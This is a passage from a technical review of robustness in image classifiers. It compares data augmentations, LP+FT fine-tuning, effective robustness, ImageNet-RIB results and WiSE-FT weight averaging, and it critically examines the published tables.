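| AugMix | 9.9% | 70.4% | 42.6% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 74.7% | 35.1% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 49.3% | 62.3% |
| StyleAugment | 0% | 38.8% | 70.9% |

The three augmentations that produced at least some images near the original improved both measures, and the two that produced almost none made both worse. This supports the weaker claim that an augmentation needs to produce some such images.

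Yoo and Yoon also make the stronger claim that denser coverage gives a larger gain, but their own results contradict it. PixMix had about one eightieth of AugMix's density at this distance but much lower error on corrupted images, and it beat AugMix on all six of their corruption benchmarks. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had almost the same density near the original, but AugMix left the error on corrupted images at 69.3%, practically the same as ordinary training, while DeepAugment reduced it to 56.7%. DeepAugment also lowered clean accuracy from 69.5% to 65.1%, a trade-off that AugMix did not show.

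A further test combined augmentations. If density were decisive, adding AugMix to DeepAugment or StyleAugment should help a lot, because it would fill the gap near the original, while combining DeepAugment with StyleAugment should help little.

| Augmentation | Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Error on corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 15.2% | 42.6% |
| DeepAugment | 31.9% | 62.3% |
| StyleAugment | 30.5% | 70.9% |
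| DeepAugment and AugMix | 15.0% | 43.5% |
| StyleAugment and AugMix | 19.0% | 49.1% |
| DeepAugment and StyleAugment | 24.8% | 53.5% |

Adding AugMix reduced error sharply, but the combinations did no better than AugMix alone, apart from a gain of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and adding StyleAugment to AugMix increased error. On a second set of corruptions, the combinations beat AugMix by between 0.2 and 1.3 points. DeepAugment and StyleAugment together also worked better than predicted. On CIFAR-100, their combined error was almost 9 points lower than the error of the better one alone, even though neither produces nearby images. Variety seems a more natural explanation for that gain than density.

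Yoo and Yoon also combined AugMix with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Error on corrupted images fell from 24.1% to 15.4%, which is no better than AugMix alone. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, error rose from 94.6% to 98.4%. This is weak evidence about the combination, because their adversarial training hardly worked even before they added AugMix. Madry and colleagues, who introduced PGD adversarial training, had reached 54.2% error at the same limit.

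Yoo and Yoon's last benchmarks, PACS and OfficeHome, come closer to fine-tuning because they follow DomainBed, a test suite whose standard recipe fine-tunes a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, and OfficeHome contains everyday objects in several styles. StyleAugment, which was harmful on CIFAR-100, raised PACS accuracy from 79.8% to 83.7%, the best result of the five. A match between the augmentation and the shift may explain the reversal, since StyleAugment varies style and PACS tests changes of style. It cannot be the whole explanation, because OfficeHome also includes changes of style and StyleAugment lowered accuracy there from 68.2% to 64.5%.

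### Augmentations designed for a known shift

When developers know how new data will differ from the training data, they can imitate that difference in their augmentations. Qu and Xie (2024) did this on four tasks in *Connect Later*. They first pretrained models on unlabelled data with generic augmentations, such as cropping or masking, then fine-tuned them on labelled data with a targeted augmentation that reproduces the expected shift.

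Two of the tasks use images. In iWildCam, a model trained on pictures from 243 wildlife cameras must recognise 182 classes of animal in pictures from 48 new cameras. The targeted augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has recorded the same species. In Camelyon17, a model trained on tissue slides from three hospitals must detect tumours in slides from two others, which use different stains. The targeted augmentation varies the colours of the two dyes in the slide.

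The other two tasks use measurements of astronomical objects' brightness over time. In AstroClassification, the model predicts which of 14 types an object belongs to, and in Redshifts it predicts the object's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe. Labels exist mainly for nearby, bright objects, while most objects to classify are faint and distant. The augmentation simulates moving an object further away. For an object at redshift 0.2, it draws a new value between 0.19 and 0.8, then adjusts the timing, wavelengths and brightness to match. At a new redshift of 0.5, events that took 20 days take 25, because durations grow in proportion to one plus the redshift.

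Qu and Xie compared their method with standard fine-tuning of the same pretrained models without augmentation, and with training from scratch using the targeted augmentation. Their method and standard fine-tuning both used LP+FT. Each cell below gives the ID result followed by the OOD result. The F1 score for iWildCam accounts for both missed animals and false identifications, and is averaged over species.

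| Task and measure | Standard fine-tuning | From scratch, targeted augmentation | Connect Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, F1 score | 46.4 / 31.2 | 51.4 / 36.1 | 51.7 / 36.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 92.3% / 91.4% | 96.7% / 90.5% | 98.5% / 94.9% |
| AstroClassification, accuracy | 78.8% / 67.8% | 68.8% / 67.5% | 80.5% / 79.9% |
| Redshifts, error (lower is better) | 0.246 / 0.277 | 0.310 / 0.286 | 0.256 / 0.247 |

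Connect Later had the best OOD result on every task. It also improved ID results on the three classification tasks, and the small increase in ID error on Redshifts was within the variation between runs. Its largest OOD gain over standard fine-tuning was 12 points, on AstroClassification. Neither pretraining nor the targeted augmentation achieved that result alone.

Generic augmentation during pretraining was not enough because it did not always link images of the same class from different sources. Contrastive pretraining, which Qu and Xie used for the image tasks, trains a network to give similar features to two altered views of one picture and different features to views of different pictures. The network can learn features that work in two habitats if crops of a lion in each look alike, but when the habitats dominate the crops, the features may distinguish between cameras more readily than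 they group images of lions together.

An earlier theory holds that contrastive features transfer well if two groups of pictures that differ only in class, or only in source, are more connected than two groups that differ in both. Qu and Xie trained classifiers to tell apart augmented pictures from two groups and used the error rate to measure how connected the groups were.

| Groups compared | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
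|---|---|---|
| Same class, different source | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Different class, same source | 0.071 | 0.198 |
| Different class and source | 0.076 | 0.152 |

Camelyon17 meets both conditions, and pretraining with standard fine-tuning raised its OOD accuracy to 91.4%, from 65.2% with ordinary training from scratch. iWildCam fails one condition, and pretraining raised its OOD score only from 30.4 to 31.2. These results fit the explanation, but iWildCam misses the condition by only 0.005, and two datasets are a weak test of a theory.

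Stronger generic augmentation did not remove the need for a targeted one either. On AstroClassification, Qu and Xie pretrained models to reconstruct hidden measurements and varied the share they hid. Hiding 90% gave no better OOD accuracy than hiding 60%. They suspect that very strong augmentation makes all objects look more alike, including those of different classes that the model should keep apart.

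Qu and Xie's main comparison does not show how RandAugment or CutMix would have performed during standard fine-tuning, because they used no augmentation at that stage. They cite Gao and colleagues, who found in 2023 that targeted augmentations beat both generic ones and CutMix on data from unseen sources.

It is also unclear whether targeted augmentation lowers ID accuracy without pretraining. In the main AstroClassification results, it lowered the ID accuracy of a model trained from scratch from 71.6% to 68.8%. But in a separate test of training protocols, a model trained from scratch with targeted augmentation reached 77.9% when full training began without a linear probe first. That is higher than the 71.6% from ordinary training, so the drop may have come from the protocol.

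The benefit was smaller for a model with broader pretraining. Qu and Xie repeated the iWildCam experiment with CLIP, a large model that OpenAI had pretrained on images and captions from the internet. Targeted augmentation raised CLIP's OOD score from 42.8 to 44.2 and the smaller network's from 31.2 to 36.9. The uncertainty ranges of the two CLIP scores overlap.

### Effects on anomaly detection

An augmentation that improves accuracy on familiar classes can still make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet. The models differed in their augmentations, adversarial training, contrastive pretraining or general training recipe. Most had ordinary training from scratch. The contrastive models had a classification head trained after pretraining, but none of the 56 was fine-tuned on a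 new task.

Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 anomaly detectors to each model. The detectors compute an anomaly score from the model's outputs, features or gradients without changing the model. The anomalies came from eight datasets, ranging from unfamiliar species to handwritten digits.

Averaged over all detectors, anomaly detection improved with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the standard model's accuracy, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. The second correlation is close to zero, so higher accuracy mostly stopped helping rather than clearly doing harm.

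Most models in the lower range were adversarially trained, and the effect depended on the attack budget used in training. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC measures anomaly detection.

| Attack budget in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 3.5% | 0.89 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 1.2% | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 13.3% | 0.71 |

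The smallest budget improved calibration but lowered accuracy by about two points and slightly worsened anomaly detection. The largest budget made all three measures much worse.

Adversarial training narrows the differences between a model's class scores, which removes some of the information that confidence-based detectors use. The simplest such detector treats any input with a low top class probability as an anomaly. Across all the models, its AUROC was 0.91 when the model had classified the familiar images correctly, but only 0.68 when it had misclassified them. The detector will therefore raise many false alarms for a model that misclassifies nearly half of its familiar images.

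Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation such as MixUp and CutMix compressed the models' features and narrowed the range of their highest class scores, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. Mixed labels probably contribute to this, since they penalise confident predictions. The detectors ReAct and SCALE, which clip or rescale activations inside the network, worked very well with the standard model but lost much of their advantage with more elaborate training. GRAM, a detector that compares feature statistics from many layers, lost only 1.7 points on average relative to the standard model.

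The pairing of model and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the model or the detector alone. A developer who adds MixUp may therefore need to change the detector too. The effects of individual augmentations are less certain, because the models also differed in length of training. The AutoAugment version trained for 270 passes through the data, one AugMix version for 180 and one PixMix version for 90.

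## How fine-tuning loses the robustness of a pretrained model

Most of the networks in the image experiments above were trained from scratch, so they had no pretrained features to lose. Fine-tuning a pretrained network can distort its features and make it less robust, even when the fine-tuning examples are ordinary. Hard examples can offset this loss or add to it, so a fair test of them needs a baseline that has already lost robustness through fine-tuning on ordinary examples.

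### How training distorts the features

Kumar and colleagues trace the loss to the way gradient descent changes the head and the features together. They analyse a linear version of the classifier, in which the extractor is a matrix $B$ and the prediction for an input $x$ is $v^{\top}Bx$. For one training example with target $y$ and squared loss $L$, the gradient for the extractor is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,(v^{\top}Bx - y)\,v\,x^{\top}.$$

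Because the gradient ends in $x^{\top}$, the update changes the features of inputs along $x$ but not those of inputs orthogonal to $x$. With many examples, the features change only in directions spanned by the fine-tuning data. OOD inputs may also have components in other directions, where fine-tuning leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

This would matter less if the head were already correct. In ordinary fine-tuning, the head starts at random or at zero, so it has to learn while the features are changing. It ends up fitting the changed features and is wrong for the unchanged ones.

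The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from the paper. The model is $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where the head $v$ is a single number, and the target is $x_1 + x_2$. Pretraining has produced perfect features, $b = (1, 1)$, so a head of $v = 1$ would make every prediction correct. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with a target of 1.

Linear probing keeps $b$ fixed and learns $v = 1$. On the unseen input $(0, 1)$ it predicts 1, which is right.

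Full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, but never $b_2$, because $x_2$ is zero in the training data. If the steps are very small (gradient flow), $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when $vb_1 = 1$, and these two conditions give $b_1 = 1.27$ and $v = 0.79$. The model now predicts the training input correctly, but its prediction for $(0, 1)$ is $vb_2$, or 0.79.

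Stopping early would not help, since $v$ rises steadily from 0 and the prediction for $(0, 1)$ is closest to 1 at the end of training. LP+FT keeps the prediction at 1, because the training loss is already zero after the probe and fine-tuning then changes nothing.

The advantage of linear probing depends on good pretrained features. If pretraining had produced $b = (0.5, 1)$, linear probing would set $v = 2$ to fit the training input and would predict 2 for $(0, 1)$. Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ would end at $v = 0.94$ and predict 0.94. LP+FT would make the same mistake as linear probing and predict 2, because the probe leaves no training error for fine-tuning to correct.

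Kumar and colleagues prove the general result for cases where the pretrained features are good and the OOD data extend beyond the directions covered by the training data. In these cases, the OOD error of full fine-tuning from a random head stays above a positive bound throughout training. The OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible by comparison as the pretrained features get closer to perfect. They also prove that full fine-tuning has lower ID error than linear probing when the features are imperfect.

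### Tests on real images

The first section reports averages over six fine-tuning datasets and ten shifted test sets, but the individual shifts differ greatly. In DomainNet, the models were fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set collected by nearly the same procedure as CIFAR-10, so the shift is small.

| Protocol | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy | DomainNet OOD | CIFAR-10.1 |
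|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| FT | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| LP+FT | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which re-create the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. The theory predicts no advantage for probing when the ID and OOD data are so alike. LP+FT did clearly worse than full fine-tuning only on satellite images, where its ID accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for full fine-tuning. It is also weaker on safety metrics than on OOD accuracy. Trivedi and colleagues connect this with simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature even when it is unreliable.

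Kumar and colleagues also chose each method's stopping point and learning rate using the out-of-distribution (OOD) test data, which gave both an unfair advantage. Full fine-tuning's OOD accuracy rose only to 61.3%, still below linear probing's 67.1%, so ordinary overfitting late in training cannot account for the gap.

They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of animal pictures in Living-17, where the OOD images show different subgroups of the same classes, such as polar bears instead of black bears. The average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small. The OOD features also moved much more than the linear theory would suggest for inputs in entirely new directions, presumably because polar bears share most of their visual directions with black bears. The probe had a much clearer effect,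 as LP+FT moved both sets of features only about 0.001.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

OOD accuracy alone does not separate robustness from general skill, because a more accurate model usually does better on shifted data too. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, therefore used effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues had introduced. It starts from the observation that the ID and OOD accuracies of many different models lie close to one line, once both are on a log-odds scale. If $\beta$ is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from a model's ID accuracy, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

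$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)).$$

The fitted line predicts that a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 will reach about 88% on CIFAR-10.1. If the model reached 90% instead, its effective robustness would be about two points.

Given the models' CIFAR-10 accuracies, the line predicts CIFAR-10.1 accuracies of 82.3% for linear probing, 92.5% for full fine-tuning and 92.9% for LP+FT. All three results in the CIFAR-10.1 column above are within 0.6 points of these predictions. The probe's deficit of almost ten points on CIFAR-10.1 therefore reflects its lower accuracy on the task, and there is no sign that it is less robust.

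Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In pretrained models it rose until partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Some remained on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

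While effective robustness declined, ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts. A developer who stopped at the peak would therefore have a model with more effective robustness but lower accuracy on both kinds of data. This loss is milder than the one in DomainNet, where full fine-tuning was less accurate than the probe.

The peak was higher when the pretraining set was larger and more varied, and when the fine-tuning examples were harder. To test the effect of difficulty, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned on the hardest 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the easiest 5,000 or a random 5,000. They ranked the images by C-score, which measures how consistently networks classify an image correctly when it is not in their training data. The hardest images gave higher effective robustness than the random ones, and the easiest gave lower, in both pretrained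 and randomly initialised networks.

But training on either the hardest or the easiest images led to lower final accuracy on CIFAR-10 than training on the random selection. Effective robustness is measured relative to the accuracy predicted from ID accuracy. That prediction falls when ID accuracy falls, so the gain in effective robustness does not imply higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The paper suggests two possible reasons for the gain. CIFAR-10.1 may itself contain harder images, so that hard training images resemble it more closely, or hard images may simply be more varied. The experiment does not distinguish between these reasons, and the first would make the benefit specific to this test set.

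Neither changing the difficulty of the examples over the course of training nor replaying pretraining images during fine-tuning preserved effective robustness at high accuracy. Replay did greatly reduce forgetting. When a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without replay, but only to 63% with it. Yet it retained no more effective robustness with replay, so for this network at least, maintaining accuracy on the old task was not enough to preserve robustness on the new one.

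Models at their peak also seem to misclassify different images than standard models do. On ImageNet, the standard comparison models all misclassified the same 4.8% of the test images, but the best effectively robust model got 237 of these right, about a tenth. Inspecting the 237 images revealed no common pattern. A set of hard examples chosen with a standard model may therefore contain images that are not hard for a broadly pretrained one.

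### Larger pretraining sets and larger losses

Most studies of this problem fine-tune on ImageNet and test on its variants. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark that fine-tunes on the variants instead. It uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, corrupted images and ObjectNet. The benchmark fine-tunes a model on one of them, measures the change in its average accuracy on the other seven, and repeats this for each dataset. The final score is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

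The table gives scores for one architecture, ViT-B/16, with four kinds of pretraining. ImageNet-21K has 14 million images, OpenAI's CLIP dataset has 400 million, and LAION-2B has two billion. The images in the CLIP and LAION datasets come with captions from the web. Training for the ImageNet models also used AugReg, a recipe of augmentation and regularisation.

| Method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | OpenAI CLIP data | LAION-2B |
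|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| LP | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| LP+FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |

The models with the most pretraining data lost the most robustness, and after full fine-tuning they were less accurate on the shifted datasets than the model trained only on ImageNet-1K. Their higher starting accuracy does not explain this, because the ImageNet-21K model started at a similar level. The caption-based training method does not seem to be the cause either, because CLIP models with a smaller architecture lost more as their pretraining data grew. They lost 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion.

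LP+FT hardly reduced the collapse, probably because every model in the table had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K and so had a working head before the experiment began. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, a random head causes the damage to the features. These models didn't have one, so linear probing had little to repair, and something else must have damaged the features.

Hwang and colleagues point to the small size of the fine-tuning datasets. The same collapse occurred when they fine-tuned on ImageNet's own validation images, which are ordinary photographs, so unusual styles cannot be the reason. In a separate test with a LAION-2B model, using fewer ImageNet training images per class lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and its shifted versions. They did not find out why small datasets harm these models so much more than other models.

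The training settings may contribute to the loss of robustness. All models in the main comparison were trained at the same learning rate for ten passes through the data. These settings could have been a bad fit for the two CLIP-type models, which learned the new task more slowly and lost accuracy elsewhere almost from the start. The loss reportedly persisted at a much smaller learning rate, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out, since other settings also matter.

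One of the eight datasets, ImageNet-A, is made up of hard examples, which are natural photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified. Fully fine-tuning the ImageNet-1K model on it lowered average accuracy on the other datasets by 4.0 points, while fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted images, raised it by 5.9. Linear probing on ImageNet-A lowered the average by only 0.1 points. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C differ in size and variety as well as in whether their images are naturally hard or distorted, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

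### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

WiSE-FT, the last method in the table, leaves fine-tuning as it is and repairs the model afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, developed it for models such as CLIP, which can classify images before any fine-tuning. CLIP does this by comparing an image's features with those of a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon". The caption features act as a ready-made head, and the resulting classifier is called zero-shot. WiSE-FT averages every weight of this classifier, $\theta_0$, with the corresponding weight after fine-tuning, $\theta_1$:

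$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

A weight that was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after it becomes 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original, and trying another $\alpha$ requires no new training. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Their main results, for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, were as follows.

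| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The averaged network was more accurate than either original network on both ImageNet and the shifted data. If two networks start from different random weights, their average classifies no better than chance, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. But these two networks share a starting point, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights, though why this happens is still an open question.

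If fine-tuning changes only the linear head, averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their class scores. Suppose the zero-shot model scores a sketch of a lemon at 5 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", while the fine-tuned model gives 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 3, so the combined model correctly predicts "lemon" because the zero-shot model was more confident. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was generally more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, which makes this averaging useful.

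Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Models fine-tuned at two learning rates differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on shifted data, so a developer with only ImageNet images could not have known which rate to choose. Applying WiSE-FT after fine-tuning at the more damaging rate removed the trade-off.

### Results with newer vision-language models

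Weight averaging still helps some newer models. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) applied it to SigLIP 2, a newer model similar to CLIP. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.5% to 82.8% but cut average accuracy over four distribution shifts from 71.8% to 60.5%. Weight averaging with WiSE-FT reached 84.8% and 72.8%, respectively.

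Recent comparisons of methods for these models often omit LP+FT. One likely reason is that the captions already supply a good head, as Wortsman and colleagues noted when contrasting their starting point with LP+FT. The results below for the original CLIP ViT-B/16 give a rough idea of what the head contributes. The first two rows come from Kumar and colleagues, and the others from the comparison by Morelli and colleagues, who took them from earlier papers. All use the same four shifted versions of ImageNet, but training settings differed.

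| Starting head and method | ImageNet | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Random head, FT | 81.7% | 48% |
| Probed head, LP+FT | 81.7% | 61% |
| Caption head, no fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Caption head, FT | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Caption head, FT, then WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% |

Starting with a good head, whether from a probe or from captions, raised accuracy on shifted data by more than ten points. Averaging then added about five more. The two remedies therefore help in different ways, and a vision-language model that starts from its caption head probably already has most of the benefit of a probe.

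Fine-tuning changes the features even when the model has a good head. Morelli and colleagues compared features before and after fine-tuning with an index that equals 1 when two sets match apart from rotation and scale. The index was 0.40 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.83 for WiSE-FT. A simple penalty on any change to the features gave 1.00, with accuracy of 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% on the distribution shifts. The penalty recovers the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that feature change causes the loss. But WiSE-FT had nearly the same OOD accuracy even though its features changed clearly more, so the amount of change alone does not determine robustness.

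In some other experiments, averaging reduced performance on the target task. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), WiSE-FT on a smaller CLIP model raised average OOD accuracy from 56.6% to 58.1% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 70.2%. Accuracy on adversarial examples stayed at about 9%, as low as in the original model, so there was no adversarial robustness to restore. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for SigLIP on image retrieval, where averaging kept performance outside the new domain almost intact but lost some of the specialisation gained from fine-tuning. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, the halfway average of a large model specialised on birds raised one retrieval score on a held-out bird dataset from 71.6% to 82.3% with no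 loss on the target birds, although this result comes from a single training run.

Averaging helps less when the original model is poor at the task. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that averaging at $\alpha = 0.5$ improved every baseline on DomainNet but none on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP does badly. Morelli and colleagues likewise report an OOD score of 30.8 on iWildCam for the halfway average and 33.1 for $\alpha = 0.8$, which keeps less of the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.6, but that figure came from another paper's run. It cannot be the $\alpha = 1$ endpoint of the same average, which is plain fine-tuning, because the best $\alpha$ would then have scored at least 35.6. Wortsman and colleagues had earlier seen gains on iWildCam despite weak zero-shot accuracy, possibly because their CLIP model was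 larger.

Later methods try to improve on a single fixed average. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) learns a separate coefficient for each block of weights from a small set of stored examples, and often does better than WiSE-FT when a model learns several tasks in turn. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) instead changed the training loss of a video-retrieval model. At equal general retrieval accuracy, its method beat averages of the ordinary fine-tuned model on nearly all the time-sensitive tests. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied averaging to language models. On mathematical problems, averaging early and late checkpoints combined the varied answers of the early ones with the accuracy of the late ones.

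All these remedies depend on the pretrained features being worth preserving, but sometimes those features cause the error. *Stranger Things* (2026) studies recognition of objects outside their usual surroundings, using training images with objects pasted into untypical scenes. Under full fine-tuning, this augmentation removed the gap between the most and least typical settings (−0.8 points). With a linear probe on frozen features from DINOv3, a recent self-supervised image model, a gap of 6.0 points remained under a slightly different version of the augmentation. The gap remained because the bias was in the frozen features, and training on the pasted images could change only the head.

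## Augmenting the linear probe or the fine-tuning stage: an experiment on CIFAR-10

LP+FT and weight averaging limit the damage from fine-tuning without changing the training images. In a 2022 workshop paper, Trivedi and colleagues tested whether altering the images could help further, and whether it matters if the altered images are used in the linear probe or in full fine-tuning.

The experiment used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that needs no labels. CIFAR-10 was the fine-tuning task, and STL was the shifted test set. The linear probe trained for 200 passes through the data at a learning rate of 30. Full fine-tuning ran for 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.00001. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

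### Better OOD accuracy, worse safety metrics

Without augmentation, the three protocols gave these results.

| Protocol | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error | AUROC for anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 91.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 0.170 | 0.62 |
| FT | 95.6% | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.137 | 1.00 |
| LP+FT | 94.6% | 86.6% | 69.0% | 0.217 | 0.65 |

LP+FT was the most accurate on STL, 2.2 points ahead of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did better on the other four measures, leading LP+FT by almost six points on corrupted images.

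Trivedi and colleagues conclude that limiting feature distortion protects OOD accuracy, but that a model may need some further change to its features to do well on the safety metrics. The table only partly supports this. LP+FT has the highest calibration error of the three methods and is no better than the probe on corrupted images. One would expect its safety results to fall between those of the probe and full fine-tuning, because it changes the features more than the probe does and less than full fine-tuning.

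The calibration figures probably refer to corrupted images, although the paper does not say so. In their 2023 follow-up, Trivedi and colleagues reran the same protocols and listed calibration separately for clean and corrupted images. The probe's calibration error on corrupted images was 0.170, the same as in the table above. On clean images, the error was only 0.041 for the probe and 0.048 for LP+FT. If the table's figures do refer to corrupted images, the calibration and corruption columns are not independent evidence, because a model that is overconfident on corrupted images becomes better calibrated when it gets more of them right at the same confidence.

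The follow-up also casts doubt on the OOD advantage of LP+FT. It used two shifted test sets, STL and CIFAR-10.1. Full fine-tuning led by 1.9 points on one and LP+FT led by 0.4 points on the other, so LP+FT's earlier 2.2-point lead on STL did not recur.

### Four placements for each augmentation

Trivedi and colleagues tried AugMix, RandAugment, AutoAugment, Cutout, MixUp, CutMix, and plain random crops and flips. They applied each in four settings: a linear probe alone, full fine-tuning alone, and the probe and fine-tuning stages of LP+FT separately. They give complete results for AugMix and RandAugment, which worked best, and for CutMix, which worked badly. Each cell below shows ID accuracy followed by OOD accuracy.

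| Placement | No augmentation | AugMix | RandAugment | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP alone | 91.4% / 81.9% | 91.7% / 86.8% | 91.6% / 87.4% | 91.1% / 69.3% |
| FT alone | 95.6% / 84.3% | 96.1% / 86.3% | 96.3% / 87.1% | 96.5% / 82.6% |
| Probe stage of LP+FT | 94.6% / 86.6% | 94.5% / 86.6% | 94.6% / 87.9% | 94.9% / 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning stage of LP+FT | 94.6% / 86.6% | 95.3% / 89.1% | 95.5% / 89.3% | 91.7% / 79.4% |

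RandAugment raised the OOD accuracy of LP+FT by almost three points in the fine-tuning stage, but by only slightly more than one point in the probe stage. AugMix helped only in the fine-tuning stage. CutMix lowered OOD accuracy by seven points in the fine-tuning stage but raised it by about one point in the probe stage.

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the first row, where a linear probe trained with RandAugment reached 87.4% on STL, more than plain LP+FT. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that pixel-level augmentations improve OOD accuracy by reducing feature distortion. Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so this cannot explain the probe's gain of more than five points, which must have come from a better head.

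However, a better probe did not lead to a much better fine-tuned model. The four probes ranged from 69.3% to 87.4% on STL, but after fine-tuning without augmentation, all four models scored between 86.6% and 87.9%. The model that started from the poor CutMix probe outperformed the one that started from the ordinary probe. Trivedi and colleagues note that fine-tuning can recover from a bad probe. Their results also imply that a probe's OOD accuracy does not reliably predict how well the model fine-tuned from it will perform.

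The safety metrics also varied with placement. Each cell here gives accuracy on corrupted images, calibration error and AUROC.

| Placement | No augmentation | AugMix | RandAugment | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP alone | 69.1% / 0.170 / 0.62 | 72.6% / 0.131 / 0.65 | 71.3% / 0.126 / 0.64 | 68.9% / 0.133 / 0.54 |
| FT alone | 74.7% / 0.137 / 1.00 | 81.4% / 0.089 / 1.00 | 78.7% / 0.082 / 1.00 | 76.7% / 0.135 / 1.00 |
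| Probe stage of LP+FT | 69.0% / 0.217 / 0.65 | 71.4% / 0.186 / 0.55 | – | 69.3% / 0.172 / 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning stage of LP+FT | 69.0% / 0.217 / 0.65 | 78.3% / 0.109 / 0.81 | 77.1% / 0.119 / 0.83 | 66.6% / 0.148 / 0.27 |

The table leaves out RandAugment in the probe stage because the published figures look like a copying error. They match those for the RandAugment probe alone to four decimal places on all three metrics. Fine-tuning raised that model's ID accuracy from 91.6% to 94.6%, so its other results should have changed too.

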